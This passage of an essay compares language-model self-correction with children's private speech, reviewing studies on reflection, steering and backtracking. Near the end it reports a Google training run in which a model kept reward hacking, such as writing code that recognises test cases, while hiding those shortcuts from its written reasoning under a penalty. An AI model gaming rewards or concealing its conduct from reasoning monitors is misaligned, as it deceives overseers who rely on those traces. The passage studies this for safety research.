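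These gains are all in first-attempt accuracy. When Wang and colleagues had their trained model criticize its own solutions and try again, its accuracy did not improve and usually fell slightly. On one problem, the model had to count the ways to pair one of four bowls with one of four glasses. It approved its solution in an attempt where it answered 1, but rejected its solution in another where it gave the correct answer, 16.

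Ryle thought that a person uses the same knowledge to do a thing and to criticize others who do it. This result partly supports him, since learning to criticize made the model better at maths. But the model did not learn to judge its own performance reliably, even though it was trained entirely on judgements.

### Why recorded corrections worked this time

Tsui's success with 5,306 traces is puzzling because Kumar and colleagues found that training Gemini on recorded corrections mostly taught it to leave its answers unchanged. Both studies trained a model on recordings and tested whether it could then correct errors that appeared in its own turn.

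The studies differ mainly in where the errors came from. Tsui tested the newly trained Llama on a fixed set of injected errors. Kumar and colleagues tested their models on fresh attempts. When they also tested on fixed errors, training on recordings worked nearly as well as their own method, which lets the model practise on its own attempts. In their programming experiment, training on wrong programs paired with right ones raised a model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, while their own method reached 60.6%.

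When the model revised its own programs, practice on its own attempts worked better than training on recordings. After training on recordings, the model got 56.1% right at the first attempt and 54.3% at the second, so its revisions broke more programs than they fixed. After practice, it improved from 52.4% to 64.6%. Had Kumar and colleagues tested only the repair of other models' programs, they might have concluded that recordings were nearly as good as practice. Tsui's result may be misleading in the same way, and finding out would require testing the trained Llama on its own mistakes.

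The tests also penalize different faults. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model has to judge whether to change its first answer, and it loses marks if it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Every answer in Tsui's test is wrong, so always reconsidering can only help. Training examples can partly teach a model when to revise. *Double-Checker* (2025) trains models on criticisms of both right and wrong answers, and its examples include a new attempt only when the answer was wrong.

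Tsui's success was probably also partly due to the data. In a reasoning trace, the same writer makes a mistake, stops and changes course partway through, whereas Kumar and colleagues used pairs of unrelated solutions.

Practice still seems to add something beyond imitating good recordings. *Critique-RL* (2025) compared two ways of training a 3-billion-parameter model to criticize another model's solutions. The other model's final answers were 7.11 percentage points more accurate, on average over three sets of problems, when the critic learned from rewards for its own criticisms than when it only imitated recorded ones.

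The traces in Tsui's experiment came from reasoning models that had learned to revise their own work through practice, in training with rewards. A second model could then learn much of this habit by reading the traces, at least for errors that somebody else had planted. The experiment doesn't show whether people's writing would have worked as well.

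## How much self-correction comes from pretraining text

People usually delete their mistakes before publishing, so it is unclear how much a model can learn about self-correction from ordinary pretraining text. Researchers can find out by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during pretraining. Post-training can't explain any self-correction in these copies, because they were saved before it began.

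### Models saved partway through pretraining

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with versions of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, on six tests covering logic puzzles, code, maths word problems and trivia. The researchers gave each checkpoint a question, reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and the word "Wait", and had it continue from there. In one version of each test, they had planted the error, usually by having a stronger model corrupt a correct solution. In the other, the reasoning was the checkpoint's own failed attempt.

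Across the 240 combinations of six tests and 40 checkpoints, the checkpoint recovered from at least one planted error in 231 and from at least one of its own errors in 154.

Both counts require only one right answer. The sets also differed greatly in size. For GSM8K word problems, there were 9,070 questions with planted errors but only 68 to 140 in each set of the models' own errors. A model that recovered by luck 1% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in 9,070 questions, but would have only about a 50% chance of doing so in 68. The own-error sets were also harder, because the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. The gap between 231 and 154 is therefore weak evidence about whether models' own errors are harder for them to correct.

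Accuracy in correcting planted errors had an average correlation of 0.76 with the logarithm of pretraining compute across the six tests. For the checkpoints' own errors, the correlation averaged 0.36 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.69. The checkpoints also wrote more often that something in their own reasoning was wrong as pretraining went on, whether or not they then got the answer right. This increase was more consistent than the increase in corrections, with an average correlation of 0.72. The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the difference, because a learner can often tell that an answer is wrong before being able to find the right one.

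The accuracy figures also count any right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that measure. Qiu and Agarwal cut off solutions by three Qwen3 models just after a mistake and had the models continue with a correct worked solution to consult. The models recovered between 74.5% and 88.5% of the time. But when asked to judge whether a partial solution was right so far, they flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones, even with the worked solution available. A model can apparently recover from a mistake by solving the problem again, without identifying what went wrong.

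The Essential AI researchers also varied the cue on one set of word problems. Some checkpoints' prompts ended with no cue, and others ended with "Wait, I made a mistake". Later checkpoints recovered more often than earlier ones even without a cue, which is fairly good evidence that pretraining itself helps. The results with "Wait" alone fitted a simple mixture:

accuracy with "Wait" = e × (accuracy when told of a mistake) + (1 − e) × (accuracy with no cue and no mention of a mistake)

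Here *e* is the share of answers in which the model acknowledges the error. Suppose a model gets 60% right when told of a mistake and 20% right with no cue. If *e* is 40% after "Wait", the model's accuracy is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%. More pretraining raised *e*.

It is still a hint, and as in Tsui's test, it always came after a mistake. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited, Not Invented* that without a hint, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens on maths problems. The models could recover from many mistakes and write the words that begin a correction, so ordinary web text seems to teach the basic skills of self-correction, but it gave them much less of a tendency to start a correction.

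### Pretraining on mistakes and retries

Researchers can also put corrections into the pretraining text. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Physics of Language Models* with computer-generated word problems whose solutions define one quantity at a time. The most common mistake on such problems is to start on a quantity too early, like working out the price of seven boxes before finding the price of one. A program inserted such false starts into the solutions and followed each with a special token meaning "go back" and then a correct step.

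The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations and tested on longer ones. On problems with 23 operations, a model trained only on flawless solutions got 78% right. A model whose training text averaged one false start per step got about 94% right. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the second was trained on fewer problems.

Leaving the false starts out of the loss made little difference, so training on them doesn't seem to make a model much more likely to repeat them. This is probably because there are usually many ways to go wrong. Suppose half of all steps are false starts, spread evenly over eight wrong steps, and the other half are divided evenly between two correct steps. Each wrong step then has a probability of about 6% and each correct step 25%, so a model that picks the most likely step picks a correct one.

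This is the best evidence that text alone can produce working regulation. Nobody prompted these models to check their solutions or rewarded them for correct answers, and they went back on problems harder than any they had read. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from going back. When the program inserted false starts less often (a 20% chance at each step), the models went back fewer than 30 times per 100 problems on average and got 10 to 14 more of the hardest problems right. Successful retries could account for that, but the models may also have learned which steps to avoid.

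The conditions were also close to ideal. The researchers knew in advance what kind of mistake the models would make, so the text covered it thoroughly, and the same writer made each mistake and immediately corrected it. In tutoring transcripts, the person who makes a mistake usually doesn't correct it immediately, and the transcripts often don't thoroughly cover the mistakes a model will make.

Detecting a mistake was much easier to learn than correcting one. After pretraining on flawless solutions, a model needed only slight further training to tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity could be calculated yet. But when the researchers used this ability to send the model back for another random try, accuracy rose only from 78% to about 80%. Adding the false starts after pretraining through light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of extra parameters, didn't help much either. Fine-tuning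 the whole model worked, but it took about as much text as the original pretraining.

*RetrySQL* (2025) applied the idea to a real 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes database queries. Continued pretraining on error-free examples raised the model's accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and examples with mistakes and retries raised it further.

### Reflection in a protein model

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, tested whether a model could learn self-correction without human language. Their model works out the order of amino acids in a protein fragment from measurements of its mass. Its usual vocabulary has no way to express doubt, so they added a "reflect" token. In up to 99% of the training sequences, they inserted a wrong amino acid and the new token before the right amino acid. They excluded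 the wrong amino acids from the loss.

A model trained on these corrections only during fine-tuning never used the token. A model trained on them during pretraining, with errors in 90% of its training sequences, used the token in 4.5% of the sequences it generated. This looks like a clear case of pretraining providing something that fine-tuning can't.

Only 12.7% of the token's uses corrected an error, while 67.8% kept the same amino acid. If the model used the token once per sequence, it corrected an error in about 0.6% of sequences. Yet the share of amino acids the model got right rose from about 71% to 79%, far more than those few corrections could explain. The researchers partly attribute the gain to reduced overfitting, since the random errors changed the training sequences each time and made them harder to memorize.

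They also picked ten sequences in which the model had missed an error and inserted the token themselves at the right place. The model then corrected two of the ten. Stopping to check more often would not have been enough to fix the other eight.

### Learning to predict a correction

These two experiments built pretraining text around errors from the start. Training an existing language model on corrections has often taught it to expect corrections without making it better at correcting errors.

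Qiu and Agarwal tested this directly with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. A stronger model found a mistake in one of the Qwen model's failed solutions and wrote an instruction for fixing it. A copy of the Qwen model then wrote the correction, with access to both the instruction and a worked solution. The mistakes and corrections therefore came from the model being trained or a copy of it, not from schoolchildren or teachers.

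Training on these corrections made the model better at predicting corrections to new problems, and the improvement grew with their share of the training. But when the model had to continue from a mistake without help, it did worse than a model trained without any corrections. The smaller model also lost 7.25 percentage points on competition maths when it trained only on corrections.

The pilot used only 20 to 25 test questions per model, and the models could already solve 86% to 92% of them, which left little room to improve. It also used fine-tuning, so more extensive training on corrections might work better. Even so, it is a counterexample to the assumption that a model that gets better at predicting corrections will also get better at making them.

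*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data containing between 10% and 90% self-correction examples, and disturbed its internal activity while it was writing. With a higher share of these examples, the model tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more likely to improve the answer.

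*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites another case, in which Kang and others varied the share of a model's training examples that showed a wrong answer becoming right. Whatever the share, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one only 3% to 5% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues try to explain such failures by separating the skill of writing an attempt from the skill of deciding whether to keep it. When a model learns to imitate text, a one-token decision after a 300-token attempt accounts for only one of the 301 terms in the loss. They argue that a reward for the final answer, by contrast, gives both skills equal credit. In their arithmetic experiments, reinforcement learning improved the decisions more than the attempts.

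The explanation is less convincing than the result, because rewarding an attempt also changes the probability of every token in it. A simpler account is that a reward depends on whether keeping the answer was the right decision, while imitation only requires the model to make the same decision as the writer. In the 7 × 8 lesson, a model can learn to predict "that was wrong" from the tutor's questions without learning to judge whether 54 is correct.

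### Why practice helped one model more than another

Pretraining text might still matter a great deal if it prepares a model to learn from later practice. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this with Countdown, a game where a player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two base models of similar size in the same way, rewarding correct answers. Both started with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60%, while Llama-3.2-3B reached 30%.

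Even before this training, Qwen was more likely than Llama to check its results, give up on failing approaches, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. Since rewards can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Llama did these things too rarely to benefit.

They therefore fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions that showed such behaviour, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same practice with rewards, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Fine-tuning on solutions with blank or meaningless reasoning left it at 30% to 35%, so learning to write more before answering wasn't enough.

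Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, provided they showed the same behaviour. Llama apparently learned a way of working from the examples, then learned from the rewards which results were right. This suggests that tutoring text could be useful even when the pupil's attempt fails, if the pupil keeps checking and trying something else. A transcript in which the pupil waits for the tutor to check would show much less of that behaviour.

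Countdown solutions are a narrow kind of text, so the researchers also tried changing the pretraining data. They found that checking and backtracking were rare in samples of 200,000 documents from each of two collections of mathematical web text. They then selected pages that contained the four kinds of behaviour and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as a question, a train of thought and an answer. For comparison, they had it rewrite pages with little of this behaviour in the same format. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, whereas pretraining usually uses trillions.

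One copy of Llama was trained on each set, and both copies were then trained on Countdown with reinforcement learning. The copy trained on text with checking and backtracking did about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little.

This is strong evidence that text affects how ready a model is to learn from practice, but it doesn't show that the text was enough, because both copies later practised on their own attempts. The web text had also been rewritten before Llama was trained on it, to put the thoughts in the first person. For the first set, the researchers told the rewriting model to include the behaviour they wanted. The two sets also came from different pages, so they may have differed in other ways.

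The text resembled a pupil's private working, in which the pupil both makes the mistakes and checks for them. None of it was dialogue between a tutor and a pupil. A fair test of tutoring transcripts would add a third copy of Llama, trained on text in which a tutor makes the same checks and then given the same practice.

The evidence also comes from a single game. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) points out that experiments that add reasoning behaviour before post-training have mostly used small datasets and narrow tasks.

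### How much a model needs to have read

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of their models' training data. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems that could share a structure but differ in setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One setting was common in pretraining, while the other appeared only in the simplest problems, and the researchers varied how often it appeared.

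When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, later practice with rewards did not teach the models to solve harder problems in that setting. When it made up 1%, practice worked even on problems with 20 operations, although the models had read only two-operation problems in that setting.

The difficulty of the practice problems mattered too. After pretraining on problems with 2 to 10 operations, practice on similar problems made the models more reliable but didn't help them solve problems they had failed in all 128 attempts. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations did help them solve such problems. This resembles Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, though the models practised without a tutor.

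The researchers also tried mid-training on problems of this intermediate difficulty. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by training with rewards did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than training with rewards alone. All these results are about problem solving, and they apply to self-correction only if it develops in the same way.

Models can also write their own mid-training text. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), models trained on their own solutions, which used several strategies, and then practised through reinforcement learning. Averaged over several tests, they solved 48.09% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 44.21% for models that had only practised. This weakens the contrast between learning from text and learning from practice, since the text can be a model's own earlier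 attempts.

Self-correction in Korean is a more direct test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, trained models with reinforcement learning and then showed them wrong solutions to maths problems in Korean. Llama 3.1 8B corrected itself in only 4% to 6% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B in 7% to 10%. These models could reason much better in English, and fine-tuning that helped them use this ability on Korean problems made later reinforcement learning considerably more effective.

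The researchers took their problems from MATHDIAL, the collection of tutoring conversations described earlier. To measure how hard self-correction was for a model, they had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 turn the simulated pupils' wrong solutions into first-person solutions that catch the mistake and continue correctly. For training, they had the same models write self-correcting solutions that moved gradually from English to Korean. Although they had a large collection of tutoring dialogues, they didn't use the tutors' replies and chose to train on one person's working.

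### Where "Wait" comes from

It would help to know which stage of training gives today's models the habit of interrupting themselves. Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait" in many models' solutions to 500 maths problems over the course of training. The table shows the stages of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2.

| After this stage | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Problems solved |
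|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| Mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Last stage before post-training | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| Practice with rewards | 12.68 | 84.9% |

The word became about a hundred times more common in mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces to the training text. Reinforcement learning then made it even more common. The timing doesn't prove which documents were responsible, but the same pattern appeared in other models. Fourteen models didn't use the word after pretraining, and 13 of them began to use it after training on reasoning traces.

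Rewards alone rarely had this effect. In 18 cases, developers had started with a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait" and trained it by rewarding correct answers. The typical model gained 42.9 percentage points in accuracy, but 17 of the 18 still hardly ever wrote the word. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and used "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. Similar expressions such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it.

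This fits the view that text supplies the parts of self-correction and practice puts them to use, but that view needs an important change. In these models, the most visible part came mainly from reasoning traces, often written by other models, rather than from the conversations and worked solutions that people publish. Tsui found the same contrast in post-training data.

A model that writes "wait" more often may or may not be better at noticing errors. To find out, Kou and colleagues gave models pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and recorded whether a word such as "wait" or "actually" appeared within two sentences. They summarized the results with a standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases:

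d′ = z(share of faulty solutions with a marker) − z(share of correct solutions with a marker)

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. In an invented example, a model writes a marker after 50% of errors and 10% of correct steps, so *d′* is 1.28. If the shares rise to 80% and 30%, *d′* is 1.37, so the marker separates the two cases slightly better even though false alarms have tripled. In OLMo-3, practice with rewards made the markers better at distinguishing errors from correct steps and also made the model more likely to write them in general.

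Counting uses of "wait" can also miss self-correction. Qwen2.5 models hardly ever write the word, but the one that Gandhi and colleagues trained on Countdown checked its results with sentences such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training, it mostly stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one combination after another until it reached the target.

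## Whether a model's self-correcting words change what it does

Children also talk to themselves less as they master a task, so the number of remarks they make is a poor measure of how well they regulate themselves. *Self-directed speech and attention deficit hyperactive disorder-like behaviours* describes a study in which Fernyhough and Fradley filmed children aged five and six working on increasingly difficult puzzles. The children talked most on puzzles of medium difficulty. A silent child may therefore have mastered the puzzle or given up on it.

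As with Winsler's preschoolers, success while talking doesn't show that the talk helped. According to *Inner Speech*, a comparison of children aged 5 to 17 found that only the five-year-olds did better when they talked aloud more, although many older children still talked. Researchers have to prevent self-talk to find out whether it helps.

### Keeping people from talking to themselves

Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough, in *The Roles of Private Speech and Inner Speech in Planning* (2010), studied self-talk in children aged 7 to 10 using a puzzle called the Tower of London. The player moves three coloured discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, to turn one arrangement into another in as few moves as possible. In one condition, the children repeated the word "Monday" once a second, which interferes with both spoken and silent self-talk. In the other, they tapped a foot at the same rate,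 which is also distracting but leaves a child free to talk.

In the first experiment, with 30 children, saying "Monday" did not change how many puzzles they solved. But the recordings showed that the children had hardly planned, even when they were only tapping. They made their first move after about three seconds, however hard the puzzle was, and talked to themselves on only 7% of the puzzles. In a second experiment, 30 other children had to work out the moves in their heads and announce how many they needed before touching the discs. These children talked to themselves on 47% of the puzzles while tapping, and they solved fewer puzzles when saying "Monday" than when tapping.

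Self-talk therefore seems to help children plan, as Vygotsky expected. Another possible explanation is that saying "Monday" is more distracting than tapping, since in the second experiment the children made mistakes in saying it on 20% of the puzzles, compared with 9% for tapping. But on four-move puzzles, the children who talked more while tapping tended to show a larger drop in performance when they had to say "Monday" (correlation 0.47). This correlation was weak or absent on easier and harder puzzles, though the researchers had predicted it only for puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

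The children in the first experiment solved about two-thirds of the puzzles while tapping, the same share as the children who had to plan. Lidstone and colleagues suggest that ordering the puzzles from easiest to hardest acted as scaffolding. Whatever the reason, these children did well with little planning and hardly any audible self-talk.

Adults seem to use inner speech when they have to change what they are doing. *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge* describes an experiment by Dunbar and Sussman in which healthy adults sorted cards by a rule that changed during the task. Participants were more likely to keep using the old rule after the first change if the researchers had blocked their inner speech. Listening for tones did not have this effect. *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* cites a study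 by Tullett and Inzlicht, who found that blocking inner speech also made people respond more impulsively when they were supposed to hold back.

Inner speech may help mainly by reminding people what to do. In another experiment that *Inner Speech* describes, adults switched between tasks when they saw a cue. Blocking inner speech slowed switching when the cue was the letter "S", but not when it was the full word "SHAPE", which named the task. *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations* reports that in most studies, blocking inner speech slows people down throughout a stretch of mixed tasks, not specifically when they switch. These experiments block inner speech in many ways, as *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* points out, which makes their results hard to compare. *The Role of Inner Speech in Executive Functioning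 Tasks* concludes that inner speech improves both self-restraint and switching but isn't necessary for either.

The equivalent test for a language model is to change its self-correcting words, or the internal activity that produces them, and see whether its work gets better or worse.

### A model in the role of a child

In *Private speech* (2026), Liang, Tay and Dennis asked instead whether a model's self-talk resembles children's. They told GPT-4o that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with toy blocks. The model wrote 20 short replies in each of eight sessions. The researchers removed descriptions of actions, such as walking over to the blocks, and kept 509 remarks such as "Ooo, blocky!" They sorted these into ten categories that psychologists use for children's private speech, including plans, exclamations and commands to oneself.

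The share of remarks in each category correlated at 0.93 with the shares for 18 children in Turkey playing freely with blocks, but at only 0.01 with those from an older study of 32 children who had a set structure to build. The shares for the two groups of children correlated at only 0.13 with each other. Liang and colleagues conclude that the content of self-talk depends more on the kind of task than on whether the speaker is a child or a model.

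A correlation of 0.93 across ten categories can overstate how similar two speakers are, because one large category can produce most of it. Descriptions of the surroundings or the task made up 48.8% of GPT-4o's remarks, and the Turkish children produced many of these too. Suppose two speakers each devote 50% of their remarks to description. One makes 10% of their remarks in each of four other categories and 2% in each of the remaining five. The other makes 2% in each of those four and 8.4% in each of those five. The correlation is 0.88, even though the speakers have opposite habits in every category except description.

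A more serious problem is that there were no actual blocks, so nothing GPT-4o wrote could make a tower stand or fall. Like the actor playing a pupil, the model could write a convincing "oops" without having dropped anything, whereas Levina's girl had a stick to pick up.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. A model that writes self-talk in response to a prompt may only be complying with it, a problem they call the "prompt paradox." They also suggest that GPT-4o describes its surroundings so much because writers have to describe what readers can't see, and that it encourages itself because post-training rewards a supportive tone. If these explanations are right, training text and post-training could account for much of the resemblance, even if the self-talk doesn't regulate what the model does.

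Liang and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment without such a prompt. They asked an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, to recall lists of 100 to 300 items, and it added fragments such as "as best you can", which it did not do with a list of seven items. They compare this to children, who talk more when a task is demanding. But a model might also write such fragments because it has lost its place in a long list, and they did not test whether the fragments improved its recall.

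### Activity that comes before a change of course

Other researchers have intervened inside models. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning or a possible answer and tries another. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that developers had made by training Llama on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The method had four steps:

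1. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked.
2. Both models processed these same solutions while the researchers recorded their internal activity.
3. For each model, the researchers averaged the activity 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the model's average activity over the solutions as a whole.
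4. They added the resulting steering direction to each model's activity as it wrote, and measured how often it wrote "wait" or "hmm".

The directions from the two models had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The models' activity has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space almost always have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Still, some agreement was likely because the reasoning model started as a copy of Llama and both models processed the same text.

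The effects of the directions are more informative. The base model's direction made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, about as effectively as the reasoning model's own direction did. Neither direction had this effect on the base model. The base model's direction did not work by directly raising the scores of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that leads to backtracking. Ward and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning repurposed a representation that the base model already had.

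This fits the view that pretraining supplies parts of self-correction and later training connects them. It is plausible that the direction originally helped Llama predict when a writer was about to reconsider, and that later training linked it to the model reconsidering its own work. That would be close to the step from observer to participant. But Ward and colleagues do not know what the direction represents, so this is only a guess.

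The evidence is also limited to one pair of models. The direction is often active when the reasoning model doesn't backtrack, and sometimes inactive when it does, so it is probably only one of several triggers. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though less than the direction did. The noise may have caused real mistakes that the model then detected, or it may have prompted the word without causing any mistake.

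The larger problem is that the researchers counted words rather than the errors the model repaired. In the Countdown and conversational-role experiments, by contrast, steering a model also made its answers more accurate.

### Eight proposals and one answer

Reasoning models write many checks that don't change the answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested three 32-billion-parameter models on maths, science and general-knowledge questions. They searched the models' reasoning for answer proposals, which are sentences after which a model could plausibly stop, such as "Therefore, I think the answer is X". The models made about eight proposals per attempt on average, but in about 87% of attempts they never proposed more than one distinct answer.

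A check that confirms a right answer isn't necessarily wasted. Attempts with two different answers also contained more proposals on average (11 to 17, depending on the model) than attempts with a single answer (5 to 9). The models may have made more proposals when the answer was uncertain, but an attempt with more proposals also has more opportunities for a second answer to appear.

To find out what makes a model stop, Cheng and colleagues interrupted it after its proposals and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted its average activity at low ratings from its average activity at high ratings to get a confidence direction. Adding this direction just after a proposal lowered the probability that the next token would be a word such as "Wait" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points.

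The researchers also computed a direction from the difference between proposals where the model stopped and proposals where it carried on. This direction changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but had far less effect on the model's confidence ratings. The confidence direction therefore represents more than a signal to stop. Something related to confidence seems to influence whether the model reconsiders.

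The effects on the length of whole attempts were large, but accuracy changed little. When the researchers kept adding the confidence direction, starting at a proposal partway through an attempt, the models made 4.18 fewer further proposals on average and wrote 1,323 fewer tokens. Subtracting it led to as many as 4.75 more proposals and about 2,500 more tokens.

This is good evidence that much of the self-correcting language in these attempts corrected nothing. If the extra rounds of checking had been fixing many answers, removing four of them should have lowered the models' accuracy more. But the average doesn't show whether the checks fixed some answers and spoiled others. Some of the questions were also word problems for schoolchildren, which models of this size rarely get wrong, so there may have been few errors to catch.

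The language still reflects some regulation of effort, since the models tend to keep working when they are less confident. For this to count as regulation of errors, confidence has to be lower when the answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues cite research finding that recent reasoning models' confidence ratings match their accuracy well. Even so, within an attempt, the ratings correlated at only 0.22 with whether the model stopped, against a possible maximum of about 0.57.

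### Changing an answer without words

A model can also change course before it writes anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal activity through the same block of layers repeatedly before producing a token. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so it can give an answer after any of them. Cui and Ye could therefore measure the probability of each answer after each repetition without guessing what the internal activity meant.

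The model ran for 30 steps on each of 260 multiple-choice questions with four options. One question asked what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish. The model first spread its probability across the options, then favoured "fish", and finally moved to the right answer, "echinoderm".

Cui and Ye counted a change as backtracking if one answer led for at least three steps in a row and another then led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of these changes, the answer the model abandoned was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as "fish" is in the starfish example. The model ended on the right answer in 52% of the changes.

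Accuracy was 34% higher when the model backtracked than when it didn't. This is presumably a relative difference, from about 39% to 52%, because a gap of 34 percentage points would put accuracy without backtracking below chance. The difference doesn't establish that backtracking raised accuracy, since the model may have backtracked mostly on questions it could get right with more steps. Every abandoned answer counted was one of the three wrong options. Either the model never abandoned a right answer, which would be remarkable, or Cui and Ye counted only changes from a wrong one.

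They varied the difficulty of the questions directly. When the wrong options were plausible, the model's probabilities took 54% more steps to settle than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was right, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 steps. The process therefore depends on the content of the question and isn't just a fixed warm-up.

Here the model's words and conduct can't differ, because a change in the probabilities is a change in the answer it would give. Huginn would have answered "fish" if someone had stopped it early on the starfish question. Its developers had trained it to predict text, without rewarding it for revising its answers, so this is some of the more hopeful evidence that training on prediction can produce revision.

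Cui and Ye describe the process as being wrong, noticing and recovering, but the evidence for noticing is weak. Huginn may start with whatever resembles the question and reach better answers as it does more computation, without detecting that "fish" was wrong. A ball that rolls past the lowest point of a bowl also comes back without detecting a mistake. Most chatbots don't repeat their layers in this way, and the questions only required choosing among four options.

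### Removing the words

Google accidentally ran something like the "Monday" experiment on a model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any model Google released, in which a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected results. Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss Google's approach to safety for Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

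Vincent Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures imply that the wording changed much more than the conduct did. Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The model would have taken about 46 of them silently, up from about 11, and mentioned about 80, down from about 89. The number it mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%, even though the vocabulary of hacking fell by 61%.

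In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking at about the same rate throughout training. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty suppressed the words, but weaker evidence about the penalty's effect on the shortcuts. The shortcuts may have become more common because they earned higher scores, and the penalty may even have prevented some of them.

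Children who had to say "Monday" planned less well, which suggests that their self-talk had been helping them. Google's model lost many of its words about shortcuts but kept taking shortcuts, so it evidently didn't need those words to do so. The comparison is inexact, though, because the model had a whole training run in which to adapt, while the children had only a few minutes, and the model could still write other words instead. Similarly, a parent who punishes a child for saying "I'll just copy this" may find that the child still copies but stops saying so.

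A model can take shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning, so developers can't assume its conduct has improved just because bad intentions have disappeared from the text or training has added good ones. These silent shortcuts aren't an example of regulation without words, because the model isn't correcting anything.

GPT-4o's talk over imaginary blocks is the clearest case of a model using the words of self-regulation without regulating itself. Many of the repeated checks that Cheng and colleagues removed with little loss probably belong in the same category. The extra uses of "wait" in Ward and colleagues' study can't be classified until someone tests whether they repair errors. Huginn is the best candidate for regulation without words, provided that it changes its answers in response to errors and not just as a by-product of further computation. Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown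 model, which mostly stopped commenting on its attempts, is a more modest example. Tsui's "Wait" experiment falls between these cases, because the word changed the models' answers but the experimenter had to supply it.

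## Whether reading guidance about conduct produces restraint

Breaking a rule of conduct often brings a benefit, whereas a pupil gains nothing by writing 54 for 7 × 8. A child gets to play with a forbidden toy, and a model that games its tests, as Google's did, gets a higher score. Following a norm therefore takes restraint as well as checking, and the hardest test comes when breaking the rule is easy and attractive and nobody seems to be watching.

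### Alone with the forbidden toys

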